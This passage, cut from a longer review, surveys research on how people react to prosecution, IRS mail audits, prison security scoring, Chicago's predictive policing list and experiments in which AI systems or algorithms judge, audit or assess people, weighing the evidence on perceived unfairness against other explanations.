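The speed cameras are the closest of these cases to an automated decision. They also record every car that passes, so the outcome does not depend on whether a police officer chooses to watch a driver more closely. Ticketed drivers faced a clear rule they could follow the next day. Agan and colleagues note that penalties for driving violations in general do not usually create a criminal record.

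### Perceived unfairness among the other routes

None of these studies isolates the effect of perceived unfairness. The courts did not ask defendants how fair the decision seemed. An official mark also brings lost work, closer supervision and harsher treatment from other officials, along with any sense of injustice. The French researchers did ask the cashiers about their managers, but found little resentment that could explain the results.

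Closer supervision cannot explain much of the 1994 result in Texas, because defendants with and without diversion were under similar supervision. Humphries and colleagues also cite several large trials in which the conditions of probation and parole made no difference to reoffending. Lost work fits the Texas evidence better, given where the extra jobs were, although committing fewer crimes also makes it easier to keep a job.

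In Boston, the effect appeared within three months of the prosecutor's decision. Anger could explain an effect that early, but so could a defendant realising that employers may now see his record and that he has less to lose. Agan and colleagues favour the second explanation. Prosecuted defendants also had an open case for an average of 185 days, which could disrupt work and family life, but if that were the main cause, people with earlier records should have been affected as well.

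A defendant in Boston rarely knows that the prosecutor on duty the day before would have dropped his case. He may well think it unfair to get a criminal record over a minor charge, but he mostly can't see the arbitrary difference between prosecutors that makes the study possible. The researchers are therefore measuring the effect of prosecution itself, whatever he thinks of it.

The size of the effect also suggests that perceived unfairness plays a modest part. Suppose the survey correlation of .10 between perceived fairness and compliance were wholly causal. If dropping a case improved a defendant's view of his treatment by a full standard deviation, more than the Canberra conferences did, the chance of a new complaint would fall by about 5 percentage points. The estimated fall was 29 points. A first criminal record may provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary encounters in those surveys,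 but the reaction would have to be about six times as strong to account for the whole fall.

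## Natural experiments inside scoring systems

In Boston, chance determined which prosecutor a defendant faced. In the tax, prison and police systems described here, agencies rely largely on a score or formula to decide how to treat someone, and chance or a cutoff separates otherwise similar people.

These studies bring a complication, because researchers often have to measure something other than the behaviour the score predicts.

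### How the IRS chooses returns

Many real taxpayers have been in the same position as the invented one with the frozen refund. The IRS used to audit roughly 500,000 Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims by mail each year. That number fell to about 350,000 in 2017 and has fallen further since.

According to Guyton and colleagues, every return that claims a child for the credit goes through a series of checks. If it seems to break certain rules, or shows other signs of a possible error, the IRS gives it a risk score and adds it to the pool from which it selects audits. Between 2008 and 2015, an average of 78 per cent of returns claiming the credit got no score.

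The IRS may audit one return but not another with the same apparent errors and a similar score, partly because the number of returns varies over the filing season. The researchers sorted the scored returns into small groups by tax year, score, and the number and type of rules they seemed to break. They kept only the groups in which the IRS had audited some returns but not others. Nearly all of the remaining returns had scores in the top 3 per cent of EITC claims.

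This left 219,504 audited and 271,733 unaudited returns from self-employed people, and 290,774 audited and 708,921 unaudited returns from wage earners. All were single or heads of household. Their average income was about $14,000 for the self-employed and $17,000 for wage earners, and their expected refunds were about a third of that.

Within these groups, the audited returns still tended to be riskier, so the researchers weighted the data. Suppose 100 returns have similar features and the IRS audits 80 of them. Each audited return counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 returns and each unaudited one as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so the audited and unaudited returns each represent all 100. The researchers also subtracted any gap between audited and unaudited people that existed before the audit. If audited people had been 2 percentage points more likely to claim the credit in earlier years and were 28 points less likely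 to claim it afterwards, the estimated effect would be a 30-point fall.

The estimates depend on the assumption that the remaining differences in selection are due to chance. Guyton and colleagues had the IRS's selection variables, which few researchers get. But the IRS keeps these variables secret, so outsiders cannot check how well the method accounted for them.

### What happened after the letter

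The letter usually goes out four to eight weeks after the taxpayer files. If she does not answer, the IRS sends further notices, and the audit stays open for about six months.

The post office could not deliver the letter to about 11 per cent of audited taxpayers, and another 42 to 43 per cent did not respond. These two groups made up 54 per cent of audits of the self-employed and 53 per cent of audits of wage earners, and the IRS refused the credit to everyone in both groups. More than 90 per cent of all audited taxpayers lost the whole credit, but only about 15 per cent signed a form agreeing that they should.

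The table gives the estimated changes in later behaviour, in percentage points, compared with similar taxpayers whom the IRS did not audit.

| Outcome | Self-employed, after 1 year | Self-employed, after 4 years | Wage earners, after 1 year | Wage earners, after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the credit | −30.5 | −9.5 | −29.3 | −13.3 |
| Files a tax return | −22.2 | −7.2 | −14.7 | −9.6 |
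| Reports wages on a return | −7.6 | −3.8 | −14.3 | −9.4 |
| Has wages reported by an employer | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Reports self-employment income | −25.0 | −6.8 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

A year later, about 65 per cent of the unaudited taxpayers claimed the credit, and an audit cut claims by nearly half. The gap then narrowed, mainly because unaudited people also stopped claiming, possibly as their children grew too old to qualify. The audited people did not resume claiming. Over seven years, their refunds were lower by an average of about $5,200 for the self-employed and $7,000 for wage earners.

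The drop in wages is mostly a drop in reporting. Employers separately report wages to the IRS, and those records show a fall of only 1 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the audited people who had jobs seem to have kept them, but many no longer put their wages on a tax return.

In the first year, the chance that a different taxpayer claimed a child from the audited return rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. That taxpayer might be the other parent, who may have had the better right to claim, or a relative helping the family get round the refusal. Counting credits paid for the same children on other returns reduces the first-year fall in claims from about 30 percentage points to between 19 and 20.

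### Deterrence, confusion or discouragement

The audits did what the IRS wanted if the people who stopped claiming the credit had no right to it, but they took money from poor families if those people were entitled to it. Guyton and colleagues cannot say how many people were in each group, because the files don't record why anyone stopped. People may have been deterred, confused or discouraged.

Some of the results fit deterrence. Reported wages fell most between $10,000 and $20,000, roughly the range in which the credit is largest, and more than half of the wage earners had no employer record of their pay to begin with. Some of them may have invented or inflated their wages to get a bigger credit, and then stopped. Others may have worked for cash.

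Other results fit confusion or discouragement better. Filing fell at every level of tax withheld, including among people whose employers had deducted tax from their pay. Low earners who have had tax deducted are often owed a refund even without the credit, so they lose money by not filing. Fear of being caught in a false claim does not explain why they would give up that refund.

Taxpayers who never received the first letter stopped claiming about as often as those who received it and did not answer. Among the self-employed, claims fell by 31 points in the first group and 35 in the second. The first group cannot have been reacting to the letter's tone, unless a later notice reached them, but they would all have noticed that the refund did not arrive. The better explanations that raised fairness ratings in the German vignette experiment would not have helped them.

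The people most likely to feel wronged are perhaps those who sent the right documents and kept the whole credit after waiting months for it. Neither guilt nor a lost credit can explain why their claims were still down a year later, by 9 percentage points among the self-employed and 7 among wage earners. Guyton and colleagues suggest that the experience of an audit may by itself discourage people from claiming. The reason could be resentment, but it could also be dread of the paperwork.

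That result is fragile. Across all EITC mail audits, including those of the riskiest returns, cleared self-employed taxpayers claimed only 2 percentage points less often than unaudited people, and cleared wage earners claimed 5 points more often. The groups were also not randomly assigned, and people who answer the IRS and win differ from people who don't.

The taxpayers with the highest estimated chance of an audit were the most likely to keep claiming. If the IRS's scoring is accurate, the audits had the least effect on the people the IRS most wanted to stop.

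The score predicts whether a claim is wrong, but Guyton and colleagues counted all claims, right or wrong. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 audited taxpayers stop claiming the credit. If 250 of them were ineligible, the audits prevented 250 wrong claims and cost 50 eligible families several thousand dollars each. If only 50 were ineligible, the audits prevented 50 wrong claims and cost 250 eligible families the same amount each. The tax records would look the same in both cases.

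### Audits by mail and in person

The results are quite different when an auditor deals with the taxpayer directly. In *The Effects of IRS Audits on EITC Claimants*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied claimants whom the IRS had audited at random between 2006 and 2009. Their reported income later grew much more than that of unaudited claimants, and their chance of claiming the credit fell by just over 6 percentage points within four years.

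The difference in claims is smaller than it first appears, because the mail audits reduced claims by 10 to 13 points after four years. Reporting differed more, since people reported more income to the IRS after a random audit, while many stopped reporting anything after a mail audit.

Guyton and colleagues explain that the IRS's random research audits often involve phone calls or meetings in which the auditor and taxpayer work out the correct figures together. This gives taxpayers much more of what procedural justice researchers call voice than a mail audit does. It also gives them a better chance to learn the rules and shows them that the IRS can check their figures, so the contrast between the two kinds of audit is not evidence for fairness alone. The audits also reach different people, because the IRS picks research cases without regard to risk but sends mail audits to people it already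 suspects.

In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) compared mail and in-person audits that both relied on risk scores. They used the 2014 returns of about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers, of whom the IRS had audited over 3,000 in person and almost 14,000 by mail. The researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the risk score, and compared how the tax each group reported changed over the next two years.

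They also separated early audits, which begin before the taxpayer files her next return, from late audits, which begin after she files it. The table shows the change in reported tax relative to similar unaudited people.

| | Early audit | Late audit |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Up 42% (about $2,500) | Up 21% (about $1,600) |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second ($71 and $127) | Up 26% (about $1,294) |

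A mail audit can therefore improve compliance, so the lack of human contact cannot by itself explain why early ones reduced it. EITC audits are also early, since the letters go out within weeks of filing. This fits the direction of Guyton and colleagues' results, although the falls in reported tax are far smaller than the drop in EITC claims.

Beer and colleagues checked whether early audits dealt with different issues, such as refundable credits, and found that this did not explain the gap. They suspect a psychological cause but do not identify it. One candidate from laboratory experiments is the "bomb-crater effect", in which people who have just been audited think another audit is unlikely soon and report less income. This would reduce compliance even if people did not feel unfairly treated.

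The in-person figures could partly reflect how the IRS chose the cases. Matching on 200 variables does not guarantee that the groups were alike, because staff who decide to meet a taxpayer may have noticed something missing from the data.

People may not recognise a mail audit as an audit. Beer and colleagues cite a survey of taxpayers known to have been audited by the IRS. Most of those audited in person reported the audit, but most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited. People who don't know they were audited cannot think the audit unfair, though they can still resent a missing refund.

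An audit score predicts under-reporting. Reported tax is a much closer measure of that than EITC claiming, but it is still imperfect because nobody audited the later returns. A taxpayer who reports 42 per cent more may still be hiding income, and one who reports 6 per cent less may have earned less that year, though falls in income should be about as common among unaudited taxpayers.

Why someone broke the rules may matter as much as how the agency treats them. According to *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, taxpayers whom auditors judged to have made honest mistakes complied better in the years after an audit. After five years, the extra revenue was 340 per cent of the tax the audit had uncovered. Those judged to be deliberate evaders, the usual target of such audits, did not respond. The persistence of the highest-risk EITC claimants fits this pattern.

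Selection by risk does not always drive people away. Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?*, found that Finnish firms reported higher profits immediately after a risk-based audit, and the increase lasted. A firm that wants to keep trading can hardly disappear from the tax system, but a low-paid worker who files mainly to get the credit can stop filing, so the same grievance could lead to very different behaviour.

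### Prison security scores

Many American prison systems assign people to prisons by adding up points for facts such as sentence length and age at first arrest. The total predicts misconduct in prison, and people with higher totals go to more secure prisons. Because the cutoffs are fixed, researchers can compare prisoners who scored just above and just below them.

Chen and Shapiro (2007), in *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?*, compared federal prisoners whose security scores fell on either side of a cutoff. An official scores each prisoner on seven items, none of which calls for personal judgement. Prisoners with 6 points usually went to minimum security, and those with 7 went to low security, the next level up. Conditions at the two levels differ a great deal. In a national survey, 14 per cent of people in minimum security had had a furlough during their sentence, compared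 with 2.5 per cent in low security.

The 2006 draft of *Does Prison Harden Inmates?* analysed 948 people who had left prison in the first half of 1987. Crossing the cutoff roughly doubled the rate of rearrest over the next three years. With controls for age, race, education and similar characteristics, the increase was about 50 per cent and could have been due to chance.

Chen and Shapiro also checked about 200 people in prison medical facilities, where the score did not decide living conditions. Rearrests did not jump at the cutoff in that group, which suggests that living conditions caused the jump in the main sample. However, only 36 of these people had scores of 6 or 7, too few for a firm conclusion. In the published version, they conclude that harsher conditions do not reduce later crime and may increase it. A deterrent effect of any size looks unlikely, but the evidence that harsher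 conditions increase crime is weak.

The score was meant to predict trouble inside prison, and Chen and Shapiro measured arrests after release, which is a different behaviour.

When California replaced its prisoner scoring system, it randomly assigned new prisoners to the old or the new rules for a time. Camp and Gaes (2005), in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*, studied 561 men whom the new rules placed in Level III, the second most secure of four levels, and the old rules placed in Level I, the least secure, so men with equal scores went to very different prisons.

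About 60 per cent of the men broke prison rules within two years at either level, and the men in Level I were no more likely to commit serious misconduct. However, Gaes and Camp (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences* that the men from Level III prisons were more likely to return to prison after release. The harsher placement therefore did not change misconduct, which the score predicted, but it increased returns to prison, which the score did not predict. This is stronger evidence than the federal cutoff because the state assigned the men at random. But returns to prison also depend on parole officers and judges, so they are not a pure measure of crime.

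Tahamont (2019), in *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports*, used the records of about 60,000 Californian men to study the cutoffs. She measured official reports of rule-breaking in prison, the behaviour the score is supposed to predict. At the time, 27 points meant Level II security and 28 points meant Level III. About 28 per cent of prisoners had a compulsory minimum score for reasons such as a life sentence, so points alone did not determine where everyone was placed. Tahamont allowed for this in much the same way as Mueller-Smith and Schnepel did for diversion in Texas.

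Men who just qualified for Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to get a misconduct report than similar men in Level III, even though reports were more common in Level III overall (24 per cent of men, compared with 17 per cent in Level II). Nearly all of the difference at the cutoff came from the least serious offences, such as gambling and bartering. Tahamont found no effect between Levels III and IV, although an earlier study of 3,000 Californian prisoners found that maximum security reduced misconduct.

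If harsh treatment provoked defiance, the men in the stricter prison should have broken more rules. Tahamont offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that Level II prisoners mostly sleep in open dormitories, where they have more company and more chances to gamble. But she cannot separate what prisoners did from what officers noticed and chose to report. Officers in a prison with less violence might report a card game that officers elsewhere would ignore.

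Federal prisons show the opposite pattern for violence. Gwinn, Harer and Langan (2025), in *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct*, studied people entering federal prison for the first time and found more violent misconduct just above the cutoffs for medium and high security than just below them, which they call an "inflator effect". The score is meant to predict violent misconduct. Sending a prisoner to higher security because of his score may make him more violent, which would make the score look more accurate than it was.

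The two results can both be true, since dormitories may encourage petty rule-breaking while more violent neighbours lead to more violence. Tahamont also describes a 2009 study in which Lerman compared Californian prisoners on either side of the cutoff between Levels II and III. Among those with little criminal history, the men placed in Level III had more friends in gangs and scored higher on tests of criminal attitudes. This resembles Becker's final stage of a deviant career, in which a labelled person joins others like him.

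None of these researchers asked prisoners whether they thought their placement was fair. A man with 28 points may resent his placement, especially if he knows that 27 points would have put him in a dormitory. But the placement also changes his neighbours, his freedom of movement and his risk of injury, and Chen and Shapiro think social influence or the psychological effects of harsh conditions fit their results best. If the neighbours are the cause, moving a prisoner to a milder prison may help him but harm the people he joins there.

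### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, the Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subjects List, a scheme to reduce gun violence by identifying the people most likely to be involved in it. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*.

The first version of the score used a person's links to homicide victims to predict who would become a *victim* of homicide. A man had a first-degree link if the police had arrested him together with someone who later died by homicide, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with an associate of such a person. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

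The police planned to list the 20 people with the highest scores in each district and everyone at the top of the scale. But some districts had few people with high scores, and a unit at headquarters reviewed the names and left some high scorers off. This gave the researchers people with similar scores who were not on the list. They compared the 426 people on the list with a weighted group drawn from 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. The weighting made the groups similar in age, race and arrest history, but the people on the list still had somewhat higher scores, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

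Over the following year, three people on the list died by homicide. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a homicide or a shooting, so the pilot had no detectable effect on the events the score was meant to predict. But homicides are so rare that a study of this size would probably have shown no clear effect even if the list had halved the risk. Homicides across the city were falling, but the fall had begun before the pilot.

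The only significant change was in arrests. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate rests on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. An arrest for shooting someone is also a different outcome from the one the score predicted, although many victims and offenders in Chicago are the same people.

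The increase could mean that being on the list led people to commit more shootings, as labelling theory might suggest. Saunders and colleagues tried to check whether the shootings took place after the list began, but they had dates for only five of the nine, four of which came after. They think a rise in violence is unlikely, partly because the police mentioned no rise in interviews. The police department told them that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. In that case the list changed whom the police caught, perhaps without changing how the people on it behaved.

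People on the list were about 50 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have at least one "contact card", the record a police officer makes of a stop or conversation, but the extra contact did not explain the shooting arrests. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders at management meetings, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

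Most people on the list probably did not know they were on it. Only one of the 22 police districts formally told them, through a visit from a commander and someone from a charity that helped former offenders. Fewer than 5 per cent of the people on the list lived in that district. People who did not know about their scores could not resent being scored, although they could still resent the officers who kept stopping them. The pilot is therefore a test of extra police attention and provides almost no evidence about how people react to a prediction.

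Later versions of the system would have been a better test. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), they predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting, without distinguishing between the two. Anyone the police had arrested in the past four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, and by July 2018 almost 400,000 people had one. From 2015, officers included the scores in arrest reports. A score could also lead to an official warning visit, after which the person might face harsher charges if arrested again.

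Some officers treated having a score as evidence of gang ties. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, while police data identified 16 per cent as confirmed gang members. A person with no gang ties could therefore meet officers who assumed he had them, which may well have seemed unfair to him. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, and the department ended the programme in November 2019. No one measured how people who learned of their scores responded.

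## Experiments in which people are judged by a machine

In an experiment, unlike in the Chicago pilot, researchers can tell people that a machine is judging them, vary how fair its decisions are, and record what they do next. But participants know they are in a study and rarely have much to lose.

### Leaving a biased lender

Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, had 809 American online workers play small-business owners borrowing from a bank. Each player got a random credit score, a random group (red or blue) and 600 coins, which could later be exchanged for real money at $1.50 per 500 coins. Applying for a loan cost 50 coins, and an approved application paid 100.

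The players knew that an AI model made the decisions. They had to apply for a loan at least once, could stop at any time after that, and could apply at most ten times. After each application they saw the decision on their loan and a chart of how many red and blue applicants the model had approved. The model was fair in half of the conditions and biased against the blue group in the other half.

| Chance of approval | High credit score | Low credit score |
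|---|---|---|
| Fair model, either group | 70% | 30% |
| Biased model, red group | 90% | 40% |
| Biased model, blue group | 50% | 20% |

An application pays off on average only if the chance of approval is above 50 per cent. Under the fair model, players with high scores gained an average of 20 coins per application. Under the biased model, high scorers gained an average of 40 coins in the red group and nothing in the blue group. Players with low scores lost coins on average in every version, and lost most in the blue group.

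Blue players facing the biased model applied about 0.7 fewer times than players facing the fair one, and rated the system less fair. Red players facing the biased model applied about 0.6 more times, though that difference could be due to chance.

The blue players had two reasons to leave, since the model treated them unfairly and made them less money. Gemalmaz and Yin separated the two in a second study with 636 new players. They put all of them in the red group and gave them the fair model's odds of 70 or 30 per cent. Only the blue group's odds varied, so the charts showed some players that the blue group was doing better than theirs, some that it was doing worse, and some that it was doing the same.

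Players who saw the other group doing better stayed about as long as everyone else, although they should have left sooner if a sense of injustice drives people away. When the researchers pooled both studies and allowed for a player's own odds, being in the disfavoured group had almost no effect on staying (0.01 fewer applications, with a margin of about half an application either way). A fall of 20 percentage points in a player's own chance of approval went with about 0.75 fewer applications.

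The second study also changed how fair the system seemed. Unexpectedly, players who saw the blue group getting better odds rated the system as fairer than players who saw equal odds did. The model that favoured the blue group approved more people overall, and some of the players' comments suggest that they took this as a sign of fairness.

This is close to the comparison survey researchers need, between people who were treated the same but disagree about how fair the treatment was. Here the difference in opinion did not lead to a difference in behaviour.

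### When people can improve their score

Real borrowers can also try to improve their credit. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, added this option in three new studies, with 368, 713 and 416 players. Before each application after the first, a player could pay 5 coins for a chance of moving up one credit band. Under the fair model, the chance of approval rose by 7 percentage points per band, from 15 per cent in the lowest of the eleven bands to 85 per cent in the highest. In every band, the biased model raised this chance by 10 points for red players and lowered it by 10 points for blue players.

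In the first study, an attempt to move up succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Success raised the chance of approval by 7 percentage points, which was worth an average of 7 coins on each later application. For a player with nine applications left, an attempt cost 5 coins and returned an average of 0.44 × 7 × 9, or about 28 coins.

The bias lowered blue players' chances by the same amount in every band, so they gained as much from improving as red players did. In Coate and Loury's model, people invest less in a skill when it does less to improve their chances. A blue player who cared only about money and meant to keep applying should therefore have tried as often as a player facing the fair model. If blue players tried less, the likely reason would be resentment or discouragement.

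There was no clear sign that the biased model changed players' behaviour. Players made an average of 4.1 attempts under both models, and applied for an average of 6.2 loans under the fair model and 6.6 under the biased one. But blue players noticed the bias, giving the biased model an average fairness rating of 17.0 out of 30, compared with 18.8 for the fair model.

The second study varied how hard it was to improve. In one version, players in the lowest band succeeded on 80 per cent of attempts, and success became less likely higher up. In the other, players in the lowest band succeeded on only 8 per cent, and success became more likely higher up. The bias reliably lowered blue players' ratings only in the second version. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that people who expect to climb judge a system by their own progress, while people who are stuck compare themselves with others. If they are right,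 a risk score built on facts people cannot change, such as age at first arrest, should seem especially unfair to those it ranks badly. But the bias did not make even the stuck players give up sooner.

The third study replaced red and blue with the players' own gender, and the biased model favoured men. The researchers told players that their bonus depended on their coins but paid everyone the same, so that women did not lose money. Women rated the biased model as less fair than players of either gender rated the fair one, while the men it favoured saw nothing wrong with it. Women still applied and tried to improve about as often. Gemalmaz and Yin speculate that the women had met such bias before and learned to work around it.

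### Why the two results differ

Disfavoured players left sooner in Gemalmaz and Yin's 2022 work but not in their 2024 work. They think the chance to improve led players to put money ahead of fairness, but their second study in 2022 had already found that staying depended on money. A simpler explanation is that the chance to improve changed how much money players could expect.

In the 2024 game, a player in the 600–650 credit band has a 57 per cent chance of approval under the fair model and gains an average of 7 coins per application. Under the biased model, a blue player in the same band has a 47 per cent chance and loses an average of 3 coins. Moving up one band would raise her chance to 54 per cent and give her an average gain of 4 coins, so it makes sense for her to stay and try to move up. In the 2022 game, a blue player with a low score had a 20 per cent chance and had no way to raise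 it.

The bias was also milder in 2024. Blue players lost 10 points compared with the fair model, whereas in 2022 they lost 20 points if they had a high score and 10 if they had a low one. At the rate Gemalmaz and Yin found in 2022, a loss of 10 points would shorten a player's stay by about 0.4 applications. The first 2024 study could not have detected an effect that small. It estimated that blue players stayed for 0.1 more applications, with a plausible range from 0.9 fewer to 1.0 more, so the two results may not conflict.

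The result on improvement is similarly imprecise. The plausible range for blue players was from 1.2 fewer attempts to 0.4 more, so the bias could have discouraged them considerably without the study detecting it. The bias lowered their fairness ratings by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. These studies are therefore evidence against a large reaction to mild unfairness, but they provide little evidence about how people react when they feel seriously wronged.

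Gemalmaz and Yin caution companies against taking continued use of a system as evidence that people think it fair. Their game had only one bank, and they point out that perceived fairness might have more effect on whether borrowers stay if they could go to a competitor.

### Less blame for a machine

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide something and the other has to accept the result. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,425 participants received an unfair share from either an AI or a person. Each participant then made the decisions in a second game, where they could punish a player who had acted selfishly, at some cost to themselves.

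| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

Far more people chose to punish in the later experiments, possibly because these added a third player who had behaved fairly. The gap between AI and human appeared in every experiment. The researchers ran experiment 2a a year before ChatGPT's release and 2b a year after it, so greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have closed the gap. Experiment 3 used an unfair share of time rather than money, and the choices in its second game had real consequences.

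Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfair share. Zhang and colleagues argue that this made participants less inclined to punish injustice afterwards, and call the result "AI-induced indifference". But everyone in this comparison received an unfair share, so the difference in their desire to punish could also mean that unfair treatment by a person makes people keener to punish, while unfair treatment by an AI has little effect.

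Either way, people reacted less strongly to unfairness from a machine. This fits the possibility that people who see no one to be angry with will not become defiant in Sherman's sense. However, defiance means breaking rules, and these participants were deciding whether to pay to enforce one. The experiments show that people may do less to uphold a norm after a machine treats them badly, but not whether they would be less likely to cheat or steal.

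*For me or against me?* also reports a milder reaction to machines. Its six experiments had 2,794 participants, and one of the experiments measured behaviour. When a decision went against them, participants thought it fairer if an AI had made it than if a human had, and they reacted less negatively. They seem to have thought of the AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased narrowed the difference.

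Henning and Langenbach found the reverse in their German vignettes, perhaps because those cases depended on personal circumstances. The effect of the reminder also matters for agencies. If people resent a machine's refusal less because they think the machine is impartial, that advantage could disappear as soon as they hear it is biased.

People sometimes choose to be judged by a machine. In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2022), participants earned money in three tasks and then let a third party divide the earnings between two of them. More than 63 per cent picked an algorithm over a person, even when the person had no information that could have led to favouritism. Participants judged the algorithm's decisions to be as fair as a person's but were slightly less satisfied with them. They reacted worst when they could not recognise a principle behind the division, such as equal shares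 or reward for effort, and the simple algorithm was more likely to produce such divisions. A taxpayer might likewise accept that a computer selects returns for audit but be angry if she can see no reason for its choice.

### Cheating when a machine checks

Tax agencies want to know whether people cheat more or less when software checks their claims. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer in a private cubicle. One student in each session won €15 times the number reported. The researchers had put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so they could tell who had lied. A student who drew a 2 could raise the possible prize from €30 to €90 by reporting a 6.

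The winner's report then went through a check. The chance of a penalty was 10 per cent if the student had added one to the true number, 20 per cent if they had added two, and so on. The penalty reduced the prize to €7.50 times the true number. A student who turned a 2 into a 6 had a 60 per cent chance of keeping €90 and a 40 per cent chance of getting €15, which averages €60. Lying therefore raised the expected prize, and the biggest lie raised it most.

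A human carried out the check for some students, and an algorithm did so for others. The rules never changed, but some students knew them, while other students knew only that a human or machine would decide whether to check them and whether to reduce the prize.

| Checker and rules | Honest | Exaggerated a little | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
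| Human, secret rules | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, secret rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, it made no difference whether a human or a machine checked them. When the rules were secret, those who lied to a machine told bigger lies than those who lied to a human, and nearly half of the students facing the machine claimed the maximum. The share who lied at all ranged from 40 to 58 per cent, but the differences could be due to chance.

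Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people worry less about how they appear to a machine than to a person. They cite a 2022 study by Cohn and colleagues, in which people cheated more when they reported to a machine than to a person, and those who wanted to cheat preferred the machine. When the rules were secret, students may have seen lying to a human as dishonest but lying to an algorithm as a gamble. This supports the idea that people feel less shame in front of a machine, which may make some of them less careful.

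Secrecy makes the IRS's rules harder to exploit, but in this experiment students lied more extremely to the machine when its rules were secret. That finding rests on 38 students, 22 of whom cheated. A student who was caught still went home with money, whereas a taxpayer who is caught can owe more than she tried to gain. A human also looked at the card in every version, which may have made the difference between the two checkers less clear.

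Nobody in this experiment was treated unfairly, and the researchers did not ask how fair the check seemed. If people cheat more when an opaque machine checks them, an agency could see compliance fall and attribute this to resentment when the cause was a lack of embarrassment.

### Performing for the machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI was assessing them, because they believed that is what an AI values.

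In one study, almost 1,800 people applied to join a paid research pool by ranking eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to a score between 10 (most analytical) and 26 (least analytical), and an even mix scores 18. The median score was 18 when applicants thought a person would assess them and 16 when they thought an algorithm would.

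In a later study, the researchers asked some applicants to think of reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These applicants ranked themselves much as they would have for a human assessor. When applicants heard that an AI would do the first assessment and a human would make the final decision, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

Another study, by Goergen and colleagues, compared how people describe themselves with and without an assessor. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.4 when nobody was assessing them, 5.6 when a human was and 5.9 when an AI was. If the unassessed answers are the honest ones, the descriptions given to the AI were the least accurate. If an employer hired everyone scoring above 6, 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. These are answers to a questionnaire,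 and real employers would use other information as well.

The difference also appeared among freelancers applying for a real job on the website Upwork. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 4.4 on the scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.0 for those who expected a human. The freelancers were not assigned to the two groups fully at random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

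This can happen even if no one feels wronged. The applicants were trying to please the assessor and may have guessed wrongly what it would reward. An employer who predicts job performance from such answers will be measuring applicants' beliefs about AI as well as their abilities.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) examined the work people produced. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade them. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned an extra dollar. Because the bonus depended on rank, workers had no reason to try less hard if they expected a more generous grader. In an earlier experiment by Strobel, described by Chugunova and Luhan, people worked less hard when an automatic system set the target for their bonus, possibly because they expected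 an easier target.

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than other workers (251 characters versus 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). They pasted text into 20 per cent of captions, about twice as often as the others, which suggests that more of them used outside help such as a chatbot. They also said they would feel less happy about a high score.

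It is less clear whether they did worse work. On average, ChatGPT gave their captions lower marks than the other group's, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher marks. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the other group's. But longer captions usually earned better marks, and the workers wrote longer ones because of the grader, so a comparison at equal length leaves out part of the effect.

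### Trials in real workplaces

The best-known case in which people responded well to a machine comes from a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers collect items from the shelves using lists. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there, described in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. According to Olin Blog, published by a business school, half the workers got their lists from a machine that seemed to rely on an algorithm, and the other half from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm.

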